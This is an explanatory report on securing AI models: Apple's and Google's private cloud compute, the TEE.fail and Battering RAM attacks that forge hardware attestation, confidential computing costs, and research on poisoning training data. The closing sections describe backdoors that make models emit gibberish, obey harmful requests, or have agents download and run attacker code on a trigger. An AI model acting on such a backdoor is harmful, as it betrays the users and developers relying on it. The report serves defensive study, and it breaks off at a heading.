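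Much of the protection at SL5 comes from isolation, such as keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection. This is a sensible response to chips that nobody can fully inspect, because a trojan that steals weights is of little use if it can't send them anywhere. Isolation helps less with integrity, because a trojan can alter calculations or unlock a machine for an insider without an outside connection. Repeating parts of the training on a different company's chips would be a better check for altered calculations, though a trojan that corrupted a model in a way useful to an attacker would be very hard to design, because the chip's makers don't know what model it will run.

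RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a later guide, points developers to processors with trusted execution environments and remote attestation. Researchers have broken these protections with physical attacks, so it is wrong to repeat one company's claim that such hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access". The protections are also part of the chip's circuitry, so a state that could alter the chip during manufacture might be able to disable them or copy their keys. A developer aiming for SL5 therefore can't rely on attestation instead of checking where its chips came from.

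## Apple's Private Cloud Compute, on its own servers and on Google's

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) combines attestation with checks on where the hardware came from, as a developer aiming for SL5 would have to. PCC handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple announced it in 2024, and it initially ran only on servers built around Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud, on machines with Nvidia, Intel and Google chips. Apple still writes the server software and the phone software that checks it, so the main change is who makes and owns the hardware. The two deployments seem to be the closest thing to a direct comparison between owning hardware and relying on evidence about someone else's.

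### Checking a server before it receives any data

A server has to decrypt a request to answer it, so Apple can't protect PCC the way it protects iMessage, where its servers never hold readable messages. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* instead aims to prevent anyone except the user, including Apple's staff, from accessing the data, and to let outsiders verify this.

At the factory, Apple lists each server's components and photographs them at high resolution, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server arrives at a data centre, several Apple teams inspect it again and compare records from independent sources while an outside observer watches. If the server passes, Apple issues a certificate for a key tied to the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside the Apple chip. A phone won't send data to a server without a valid certificate.

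The server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine, and nobody can add to the list of permitted programs while the server is running. Apple left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use, including those for emergencies. The only logs that can leave the machine are of types Apple defined in advance.

Apple enters the hash of every software release in a transparency log. Before a phone sends a request, it checks each server's signed statement of what software the server is running against this log. The phone then encrypts the request so that only servers whose software matches an entry in the log can read it. If an administrator installed modified software on a server, the phone would find no matching entry and would not use that server.

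Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can inspect what each hash represents, but it allows itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log. The phone checks only that the release is listed, so people may use a release for months before any outsider examines it. If Apple ran a special version to spy on users, its hash would still remain in the log, and researchers would notice if Apple never published the matching software.

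Apple controls nearly every part of this arrangement. It designs the chip, signs the software, runs the log and writes the phone software that does the checking. Someone who suspects Apple can inspect the published software, but has to trust Apple's chip to correctly identify the software that is running.

### Why one compromised server can't target one person

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat a server's protections. It therefore tries to prevent an attacker who has compromised a single server from using it to spy on a chosen person. Apple calls this approach target diffusion.

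The information used to route a request contains nothing that identifies the user. A single-use credential proves that the request is legitimate without revealing who sent it, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. Apple's load balancer, which assigns requests to servers, then picks a small group of servers without access to the user's identity. The phone encrypts the request for that group only.

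Suppose, with invented numbers, that PCC has 5,000 servers, one is compromised, and each phone encrypts its request so that 50 servers can decrypt it. If the load balancer picks those 50 at random, the compromised server can decrypt 1% of requests (50/5,000). If someone sends 100 requests, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that it can decrypt at least one. Some users' data is at risk, but the attacker can't choose whose. To reach a particular person reliably, the attacker would have to compromise a large share of the servers, which is more likely to attract attention. The attacker could also try to steer requests to the compromised server by internet address, but would have to take over both the load balancer and the relay run by another company.

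The same arrangement limits tampering with answers. An intruder who altered the model on one server could affect any users who reached it, but could not target a specific user by name. However, the server decrypts and can read each request, so altered software could still target requests that mention a particular company or person.

### Moving to machines Apple does not own

According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Google Cloud handles the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and work that requires the model to use other software. Apple still uses its own servers. It built the latest models with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who thinks Apple needed Google's technology and had to find a way to use it without damaging its own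 reputation for privacy. That seems likely, since Apple would have had little reason to expand beyond its own hardware if it had wanted only better security.

The Intel processors have a trusted execution environment called TDX, which isolates a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware) from the rest of the server. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs provide similar isolation for the model's calculations. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* states that Google's Titan chip sits between the memory that holds a machine's start-up code and the parts that run it. This position lets the chip check the code before it runs.

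| | Apple's servers | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Main chips | Apple | Nvidia, Intel and Google |
| Owner of the machines | Apple | Google |
| Basis for attestation | Apple's Secure Enclave | At least two independent vendors for sensitive components |
| Check on the hardware | Photographs, seals and inspection on arrival | An append-only ledger of all hardware in use |
| Who approves the server software | Apple | Apple |

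A cloud customer who uses a trusted execution environment normally ignores the host (the software underneath the virtual machine) because the hardware is supposed to keep it out. But a malicious host can sometimes infer secrets from side effects such as how long a calculation takes, so Apple's rules on publication and administrator access cover the host too. Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Apple and Google built an open-source host for this purpose.

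Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) describes a four-level scale for cloud AI security that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented in June 2026. Level 0 services rely mostly on company policy. Level 1 adds an isolated system that auditors can examine, level 2 adds public verification and protection against targeting, and level 3 adds defences against side effects and tampered hardware. The scale is a useful description of Apple's aims but not an independent rating, because Apple wrote it and the top level closely matches what Apple says it has built.

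Apple's ledger lists all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. An attacker who substituted another machine would therefore need to get it into the ledger or make it pass for one already listed. The ledger can't show that a listed machine was sound when it was added. Apple photographs its own servers but doesn't mention photographs of Google's in its announcement. InfoQ interprets the ledger as tracking every physical component without relying on Google's attestation, which is more than Apple claims.

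### Why a forger would have to break two roots of trust

For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple bases its software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple doesn't specify in its announcement which vendors cover which components, but one such pair could be Intel's processor and Google's Titan chip.

Suppose an attacker changes a server's software and has also stolen the Intel processor's signing key. They can then sign a false statement that the server is running approved software, but Titan still signs a hash of the software that actually started. That hash isn't on the approved list, so the server fails the check and receives no data. To pass both checks, the attacker would also need to steal Titan's key or make Titan record the wrong hash.

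If an attacker had a 2% chance of breaking each root, and the two chances were independent, the chance of breaking both would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If there were also a 1% chance of a shared weakness that defeated both at once, the total would be slightly over 1%, nearly all of it from the shared weakness.

On its own servers, Apple relies on one root of trust, the Secure Enclave. In this respect, the servers it rents from Google could give stronger evidence than its own, especially to someone who doesn't trust Apple's chips.

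Physical access is the most obvious shared weakness. Researchers have used it to forge attestations for both Intel and Nvidia hardware, and people who work in Google's data centres can reach both chips in the same machine. If Apple relied on only those two for a component, one intruder might be able to defeat both, though including Titan would make this harder. A shared manufacturer is less of a concern with Intel and Nvidia than with AMD and Nvidia, because Intel makes most of its server processors itself.

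A hardware trojan in the GPU might expose user data without forging anything, because the GPU works on decrypted data. A second signature on the list of running software would not reveal a change to the GPU's circuits. Nvidia therefore overstates the protection its technology provides when it says that not even the system's builders can look at a user's data.

A second root also doesn't help if Apple approves a flawed or backdoored release, because both roots would correctly show that the approved release was running.

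Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies, so a single government could also compromise several of them at once. Sandhu asks what would happen if Google had to comply with a government request that Apple would have fought. If the protections work, Google alone should be able to hand over only encrypted data. A government might order Google to help with a physical attack on its machines, although target diffusion would make it hard to find a particular person's requests.

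The two-root rule is also mainly about privacy, so it might not cover a component that could corrupt an answer without leaking data. This gap is probably small, because most components that could change an answer in a way useful to an attacker would also have access to the request.

### What Apple has published since June

In June 2026, Apple said that PCC on Google Cloud would gradually reach its full set of protections during a summer preview. As of early December, Apple does not appear to have announced that all of them are in place. It also promised to publish all the software, give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode, and update its security guide later in the year.

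Apple has revised the guide since it first appeared. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, lists new chapters on AI agents, speech, image generation and private database searches. None of the titles mentions Google Cloud. The chapters may still cover it, but none is an obvious counterpart to those on Apple's own hardware. InfoQ noted that Apple also had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it was using. For now, the case for the ledger and the two-root rule seems to depend mostly on Apple's own statements. The original version of PCC has had more outside scrutiny, including two audits and a researcher's discovery of a serious flaw.

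### The flaw a researcher found in the start-up program

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a Virtual Research Environment that lets outsiders study PCC by running its software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple also released the source code for some important components and offered rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek.

Drinor Selmanaj, founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry, used this environment to find a flaw, CVE-2026-20685, for which Apple awarded him $150,000 (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). His own account, *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Sentry, 2026), traces the flaw to the program that sets up a server when it starts. This program has full control of the machine and installs the rest of the software, which it downloads in bundles.

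The program didn't properly check where it was putting the files it unpacked, so Selmanaj could place files elsewhere on the machine before its normal services started. He used this to redirect telemetry, the measurements a server sends about its work, to a server he controlled.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker first had to supply the server's start-up configuration. They could then leave out the hash that would have exposed an altered bundle, because PCC treated it as optional. Apple's published source code included a function to validate this part of the configuration, but the function was empty.

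MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record, describes the attacker as someone in a "privileged network position" who might be able to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed the flaw by improving validation in release 5E290.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, or medium severity. That rating seems fair for the general public, since a stranger on the internet could not have exploited the flaw. But PCC is meant to stop attackers such as insiders, or intruders already inside the data centre's network.

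Attestation did not reveal this flaw because the faulty program was part of the software Apple had approved and listed in the log. Selmanaj found it because Apple let outsiders run and study that software. MITRE lists every release before the fix as affected, so the flaw may date from 2024, although such records sometimes include all earlier releases by default.

### What the auditor examined

Apple commissioned an audit of how it provisions PCC servers, meaning how it prepares them and issues their certificates (described on Apple's certifications page). The accounting firm EY reported in June 2026 that Apple's controls had been effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. The audit repeated one that Apple (2025) published for the year to July 2025.

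Apple can issue certificates only when members of three separate teams take part. They may process thousands of servers in one session, so a software toolkit runs most of the steps. Each server must pass five checks to get a certificate. The toolkit compares the software on the server with the approved hashes in the transparency log. It also confirms that the offline devices that sign certificates have not issued any outside these sessions.

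A phone can cryptographically verify a server's certificate, but not whether Apple's staff inspected the server before issuing the certificate. EY's audit finding gives some assurance that they followed the inspection procedure, although it doesn't show that the procedure would catch a well-hidden change to a chip.

EY explicitly gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. It also did not assess physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which provide data centre space for some PCC servers. Apple reviews those companies' audit reports each year. So even before the move to Google Cloud, Apple did not control all the buildings where PCC ran and relied on other companies' audits for part of its physical security.

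The audit period ended before Apple announced the Google Cloud extension, so the result does not cover Google's machines. EY allows only Apple, members of Apple's security research device programme and Apple's enterprise customers to rely on the report. Ordinary iPhone owners may read it at their own risk.

### What PCC's checks reveal about the model

Apple protects its model files with the same mechanism it uses for its code. This should stop an intruder from replacing the weights on a server with altered ones, but it would give the same protection to a model that someone had backdoored during training.

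Inspecting the published software would not reveal such a backdoor. Apple's promise to publish the operating system, applications and other programs does not mention the weights. In its 2026 announcement, Apple credited Google's Gemini technology but provided no signed record of the data and code used to train the models. The 2026 change therefore involved another company in making the model as well as the hardware, but Apple's new checks cover only the hardware and the software that runs the model.

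A training record like the ones PAL\*M produces could fill part of this gap if it included the hash of the weights that PCC loads. Outsiders could then connect the model on a server to a particular training run.

PCC's privacy protections could also make a backdoor harder to investigate. The servers delete each request after answering it, so nobody could later search Apple's records for suspicious answers. Investigators would have to rely on copies users had kept or try to trigger the backdoor themselves.

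### Google's Private AI Compute

Google has a similar service for its own users, Private AI Compute, and owns more of the supply chain behind it than Apple does behind PCC. Google develops the Gemini models, designs the Titan security chip and the TPUs that run the models, and operates the service on its own infrastructure. Yet when the service launched in November 2025, outsiders could verify less about it than about PCC.

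In PCC, the phone compares a server's attestation with a public log. In Google's service, an internal Google system checked the attestation and let approved servers use a secret key that phones were set up to recognise, so the phone had to trust that Google's system had checked correctly. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company published hashes of the server programs but had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises the service as hard to verify because its code is closed and researchers had no copies of the programs to examine.

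Google let the security consultancy NCC Group audit its service, which took 100 person-days. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports several flaws, including a way to identify users from the timing of their requests under particular conditions, which NCC Group considered hard to exploit. NCC Group concluded that the service protected users well against rogue employees, but that Google could still expose users' data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization", for instance by having its internal system approve a modified server.

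Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable. A chip has to work on decrypted data, so whoever designs it could add a hidden way to leak that data. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist but are far too slow for modern AI models.

Their argument applies equally to Apple's chips and Nvidia's, but it doesn't imply that one company must control both the hardware and the approval of servers. On Google Cloud, Apple approves the software while other companies make the chips and run the machines. To run a modified server there, Google would have to defeat Apple's checks, which under the two-root rule would also mean forging evidence from another vendor. Apple could still approve malicious software, but the log would hold a lasting record of it.

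Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google has published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of another audit. Devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. Google also plans to let the service remember information between sessions, with the decryption keys kept only on users' devices. This could make tampering more harmful, because if a compromised server altered someone's stored memory, the change might affect answers long after Google had repaired the server.

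In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported that Google had paired its first confidential TPU with AMD processors instead of its own. The likely reason, according to TechRadar, is that Google's audited security software works only on x86, the processor family that AMD and Intel make.

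## TEE.fail: forged proof of what a server is running

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a way to forge the signed attestations that Intel's server processors produce to show what software they are running. The attack used equipment that cost under $1,000, and it requires opening a server with a suitable processor. Attestation can therefore spare a customer from having to trust the operator's software, but someone still has to guard the hardware.

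### How a server shows what it is running

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, explains how a server proves what it is running. A customer who rents a confidential virtual machine, which runs inside a TEE, gives the cloud company a file containing the software to run. The company's systems copy the file into memory and pass it to the processor's TEE, which computes a hash of it, called the measurement. The processor puts the measurement in a report with its model, firmware version and a unique identifier. It then signs the report with a key that the chip's maker vouches for in a certificate.

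The customer's computer checks that the certificate leads back to the maker's public key and that the signature on the report is valid. It then compares the measurement with the expected hash. If everything matches, it sends the data, or the keys that unlock it. The report can also contain a key for encrypting the connection. This ties the connection to the software the processor measured, so an attacker can't copy an uncompromised machine's report and reuse it on another machine.

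The customer still needs to know what the expected hash represents. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines as a compiled program but keeps the source code private, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. Customers can confirm that Google's firmware is running but can't easily find out everything it does.

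The measurement also covers only what was in memory at the start, so software loaded later goes unverified unless the starting software checks each piece before running it. ANSSI concluded in 2025 that no cloud company let customers verify this whole chain for confidential virtual machines.

### Joining the processor's report to the GPU's

GPUs have their own memory and firmware, so a report from the main processor covers only part of an AI server. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have their own keys and sign a separate report on their firmware and settings. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the two reports are used together. The customer checks both, and the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the checks succeed. Data is then encrypted as it travels between the processor and the GPU,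 and between GPUs.

The customer also needs to know that both reports describe the same machine. Software inside the confidential virtual machine can link the reports by fetching the GPU's and passing it on. The customer trusts that software because the processor measured it. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can therefore pair it with a genuine report from a GPU in another machine.

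### Reading a key from encrypted memory

A server's memory chips are separate from its processor, so the processor encrypts what it writes to them. The researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the two and recorded the encrypted data as it passed. They could learn something from the data despite the encryption because Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, which produces the same result whenever the processor writes the same value to the same place.

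Suppose a program stores one of two known values at a particular place in memory, depending on one digit of a secret key. An observer who has already seen the encrypted form of each value there can tell which one the program stored, and so learns the digit. Chuang, Seto and colleagues applied this idea in *TEE.fail* to the small Intel program whose certified key underpins all of a processor's attestations. They recovered the key by watching the program make a single signature.

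Intel's older protection for ordinary PCs did not encrypt memory deterministically, but it covered only 512 megabytes. Intel changed the design for servers so that it could cover a terabyte.

Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs mostly from second-hand parts, and the Ritual engineer puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. The Intel machines were fully updated and received the highest trust rating from Intel's checks. A key from one of these machines let the researchers sign a report about any software on any computer, including one with no TEE switched on. They forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at the highest rating.

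TEE.fail describes extracting a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. AMD's newest defence against this kind of leak was turned on. The leak is serious, but the key belonged to the customer's software and was not AMD's own attestation key.

The researchers did not break Nvidia's GPU either. They took a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, alongside a forged Intel report. Their AI programs then passed Nvidia's checks while running with no protection.

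### What the forgeries did to working services

The researchers tested the AI forgery on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running applications inside Intel's TEE. One application was a chat interface for a language model. Its users would have seen valid evidence from both Intel and Nvidia while the operator could read their conversations. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they could also "provide you with incorrect output" and still fake a successful attestation. For someone worried about integrity, this matters more than the loss of secrecy, because an operator could replace the model and the customer's checks would still succeed.

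The other targets were blockchain services. BuilderNet assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. On a test copy, the researchers showed that a dishonest operator could steal configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. Secret Network, which runs private contracts, gives every participating machine the same master key. The researchers extracted a private key from one machine and used it to get the master key, which exposed the whole network's secrets.

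The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because a forged report looks the same as a real one and victims might not know they had been attacked.

### Battering RAM and WireTap

Two related attacks had come out a few weeks earlier. Both worked on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory, and on an older generation of Intel processors.

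| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the device does | Interferes with memory signals | Records encrypted data | Records encrypted data |
| Whose attestation it could forge | AMD's | Intel's, for SGX | Intel's, for SGX and TDX |

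SGX is Intel's older TEE and, unlike TDX, protects only part of a program. WireTap used the same principle as TEE.fail and came from some of the same people.

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, instead uses a device that misdirects the processor to memory it should not be able to reach, so an attacker can replace new encrypted data with old. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that the researchers defeated AMD's attestation by recording the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and putting it back while a backdoored one was starting. The AMD processor then signed a report that the backdoored machine was genuine, so an attacker does not need to learn AMD's signing key.

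Keysight noted on 22 October that these attacks did not directly apply to DDR5 or TDX. TEE.fail came out six days later and worked on both.

### Replies from Intel and AMD

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's position that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its products' protections. It lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no mitigations. Nvidia does not seem to have published its own advisory.

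Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to keep working for the foreseeable future. Software can avoid some of the leaks, but the researchers warn that this is likely to be expensive.

The chip makers can fairly say that they had always excluded physical attacks from their security guarantees. ANSSI reminded customers of this four weeks before TEE.fail, but also complained that companies often sell the technology as though running software on someone else's server were as safe as running it on your own.

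NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises that protection extends to models installed on a customer's premises. A developer might want this to send a private model to a bank without letting the bank copy the weights. But the server would be in the bank's own building, giving the bank all the physical access that TEE.fail requires.

Some attacks need only software. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research in which software on the host traced which parts of memory an Intel confidential virtual machine was using. These access patterns can reveal secrets, but they are much less useful to an attacker than a stolen attestation key. AMD regards the techniques as already known and outside the scope of its protections.

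### Which machines need guarding

A forger doesn't need access to the data centre they are impersonating, because they can buy a server, extract its Intel key at home and sign reports there. Guards at the cloud company's building won't prevent this if a customer's computer accepts a valid report from any genuine Intel processor. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone could run Google's published firmware on a server in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google Cloud, because nothing in the report shows who has the machine.

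The customer can reduce this risk by accepting only listed processors. As an invented example, if each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a stolen key, then a million acceptable chips almost certainly include at least one stolen key (1 − 0.99999^1,000,000 is over 99.99%). With 5,000 listed chips, the chance is about 5%, and it should be lower still if all of them are in guarded buildings. Apple's ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in PCC could serve as this list. PCC also uses two roots of trust, so a stolen Intel key alone might not be enough to forge the proof.

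A dishonest chip maker could forge this proof without an interposer by issuing a certificate for a key that was never inside a chip. ANSSI lists attacks by the manufacturer, or by someone in its supply chain, among those that confidential computing does not address.

Physical control and attestation therefore cover different risks. Attestation can expose altered software that an administrator installs remotely, which a locked building does little to prevent, but it does little to protect against someone who opens the server.

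### When the operator is the suspect

Many customers want attestation because they don't trust the company operating the servers, but that company also controls physical access to them. If customers have to trust it to guard the machines, attestation may gain them little.

The objection seems right for a small or unknown operator. Several blockchain networks had let anyone with a valid report join, which the WireTap researchers advised against. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had additional entry rules or added some.

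Attestation still makes cheating harder at a large cloud company. Many employees may be able to change software remotely, but far fewer can carry a device past the guards, install it in a working server and come back for the results. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. They would leave none on the machine, but colleagues might still notice them or cameras might record them.

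This helps much less if the company's leadership orders the attack, because the guards work for the company. ANSSI advises customers who fear a targeted attack by their cloud provider to find a provider they trust or use their own guarded hardware.

A government could also compel the company to help. The Ritual engineer argues that orders to both a cloud company and a chip maker could defeat a TEE without anyone touching a server, and cites the roughly 11,000 national security letters the US government issued in 2023. Those letters cover only limited records, such as subscriber details, so a demand for signing keys would probably need some other legal power. The engineer also admits to speculating about which keys Intel and AMD keep. The broader worry is still reasonable, because attestation can't show whether the companies behind it are acting freely.

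Customers can also check integrity by running the same work with several operators and comparing the answers. One honest operator is enough to produce a disagreement, and if each of three operators independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.05^3, or about 0.01%. Secrecy gets worse, because any of the three could leak the data, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 14%. For an AI model, the operators would need software that gives identical results on different machines, or the customer would have to decide how much difference to allow.

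### Tying a chip to a place

Since TEE.fail, several groups have worked on showing where a processor is and who has it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes "Data Center Execution Assurance", which adds evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre. Flashbots, the research company behind BuilderNet, says it combines a root of trust from the chip maker with one from the data centre's operator.

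Intel has a simpler scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator signs a statement that it controls the processor with a particular identifier, and customers reject reports from processors that lack such a statement. Resetting the processor gives it a new identifier, so reports forged under the old one stop working. When the Ritual engineer wrote in 2026, Intel had published the specification but not the tools. Microsoft and Amazon already use their own systems to sign evidence that a machine is in their cloud, and Google was reportedly working on something similar for Intel's TEE.

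These signatures work well against an attacker who keeps the server in a basement, but they are weak evidence if the suspected attacker is the operator that signs them. An alliance also named Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that particular hardware is where its operator says. This adds an outside check, but someone has to check every processor, and a visit can't show what happens to the machine afterward.

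Customers can also estimate a server's location from how quickly it replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so a server that replies in 0.79 milliseconds must be within 79 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) combined such measurements from 168 places around the world. It located a rented Nvidia B200 to within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations it tried.

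A dishonest operator could put an ordinary computer near the claimed site to answer the network test quickly while the GPU ran elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay try to prevent this by also recording tiny timing differences inside the GPU, which work as a fingerprint. This doesn't seem to be enough, because the network test times a simple reply that any computer can give, and fingerprinting takes about 2.5 seconds, long enough to fetch a fingerprint from a GPU anywhere on Earth. Even an honest result of 44 km could cover a whole city, so it wouldn't show which building the GPU is in.

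A tamper-evident enclosure addresses the physical attack more directly, because someone has to open the server to fit an interposer. Banks already use small security modules that erase their keys when someone breaks into them. Apple's PCC servers have seals and a tamper switch. Doing the same for every AI server would be harder, because technicians regularly replace parts and the processor would have to stop attesting after an unauthorised opening. The customer would also need a list of the processors in such enclosures, because otherwise a forger could use a processor that isn't in one.

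The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to build the protection into the chip. One of its projects, due to take four years, would regenerate a signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon. Probing the chip tends to destroy these variations.

### What confidential computing costs on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs by running each job with and without the protection.

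| Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with improved software | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running a large model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |
| Running a model with unsuitable software or settings | 30% to 40% |

The protection hardly slowed the GPUs' calculations. Most of the slowdown came from encrypted communication. Sending one command to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds with the protection on and 3.45 without it. A simulated step of text generation with about 181 commands took 2.41 times as long as without protection when the commands were sent separately, but only 1.04 times as long when they were bundled. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results. A slowdown of 10% to 13% would add three or four days to a 28-day run.

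The company's name suggests that it may benefit from a finding of low overhead, but the paired tests are a sensible method. NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead for running models on Blackwell. Neither result covers training across many servers, which is how developers train their largest models. Asad and Grunseid also left out the time that attestation and start-up take.

Their server had a Xeon 6 processor, which is on Intel's list of processors affected by TEE.fail, so anyone using the same hardware would still have to guard it. Developers with their own guarded data centres could feasibly switch the protection on for most inference. ANSSI encourages customers to use it on dedicated hardware as an extra layer of defence.

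## Poisoned training data

Confidential computing can stop a machine's operator from interfering with a training run, but the model still learns from whatever text the developer supplies, and most of that text comes from strangers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, accounts for 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset. A developer could own its chips, code and data centres and still train a backdoor into its model if someone had planted poisoned text in those web pages.

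### About 250 documents, whatever the model's size

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. This made large models look safer, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share matters at all.

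The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

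The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

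The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The same number may work on larger models because they learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text in their training data.

During fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

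The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining, the first and longest stage, survive post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also warn that planting more complex behaviour might take more poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, which goes beyond the evidence because the largest model tested had 13 billion weights.

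### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and also put their models through post-training. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

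They used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's computers without the attacker's help. The table gives the share of test requests on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
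|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger, so a developer checking their abilities would not have noticed the backdoor.

However, this took 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training tokens. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, and the rare string, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests. Training a model to take a harmful action that survives post-training seems to require many more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish, although Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective trigger at these lower levels.

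The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that larger models kept less of its effect after post-training. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. The trigger may explain why the two studies disagree, because post-training constantly adjusts a model's ordinary answers but may never touch a behaviour that stays dormant until triggered. All these models are tiny by current standards, so nobody can safely extrapolate from them to the leading ones.

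### Getting past the crawler and the filters

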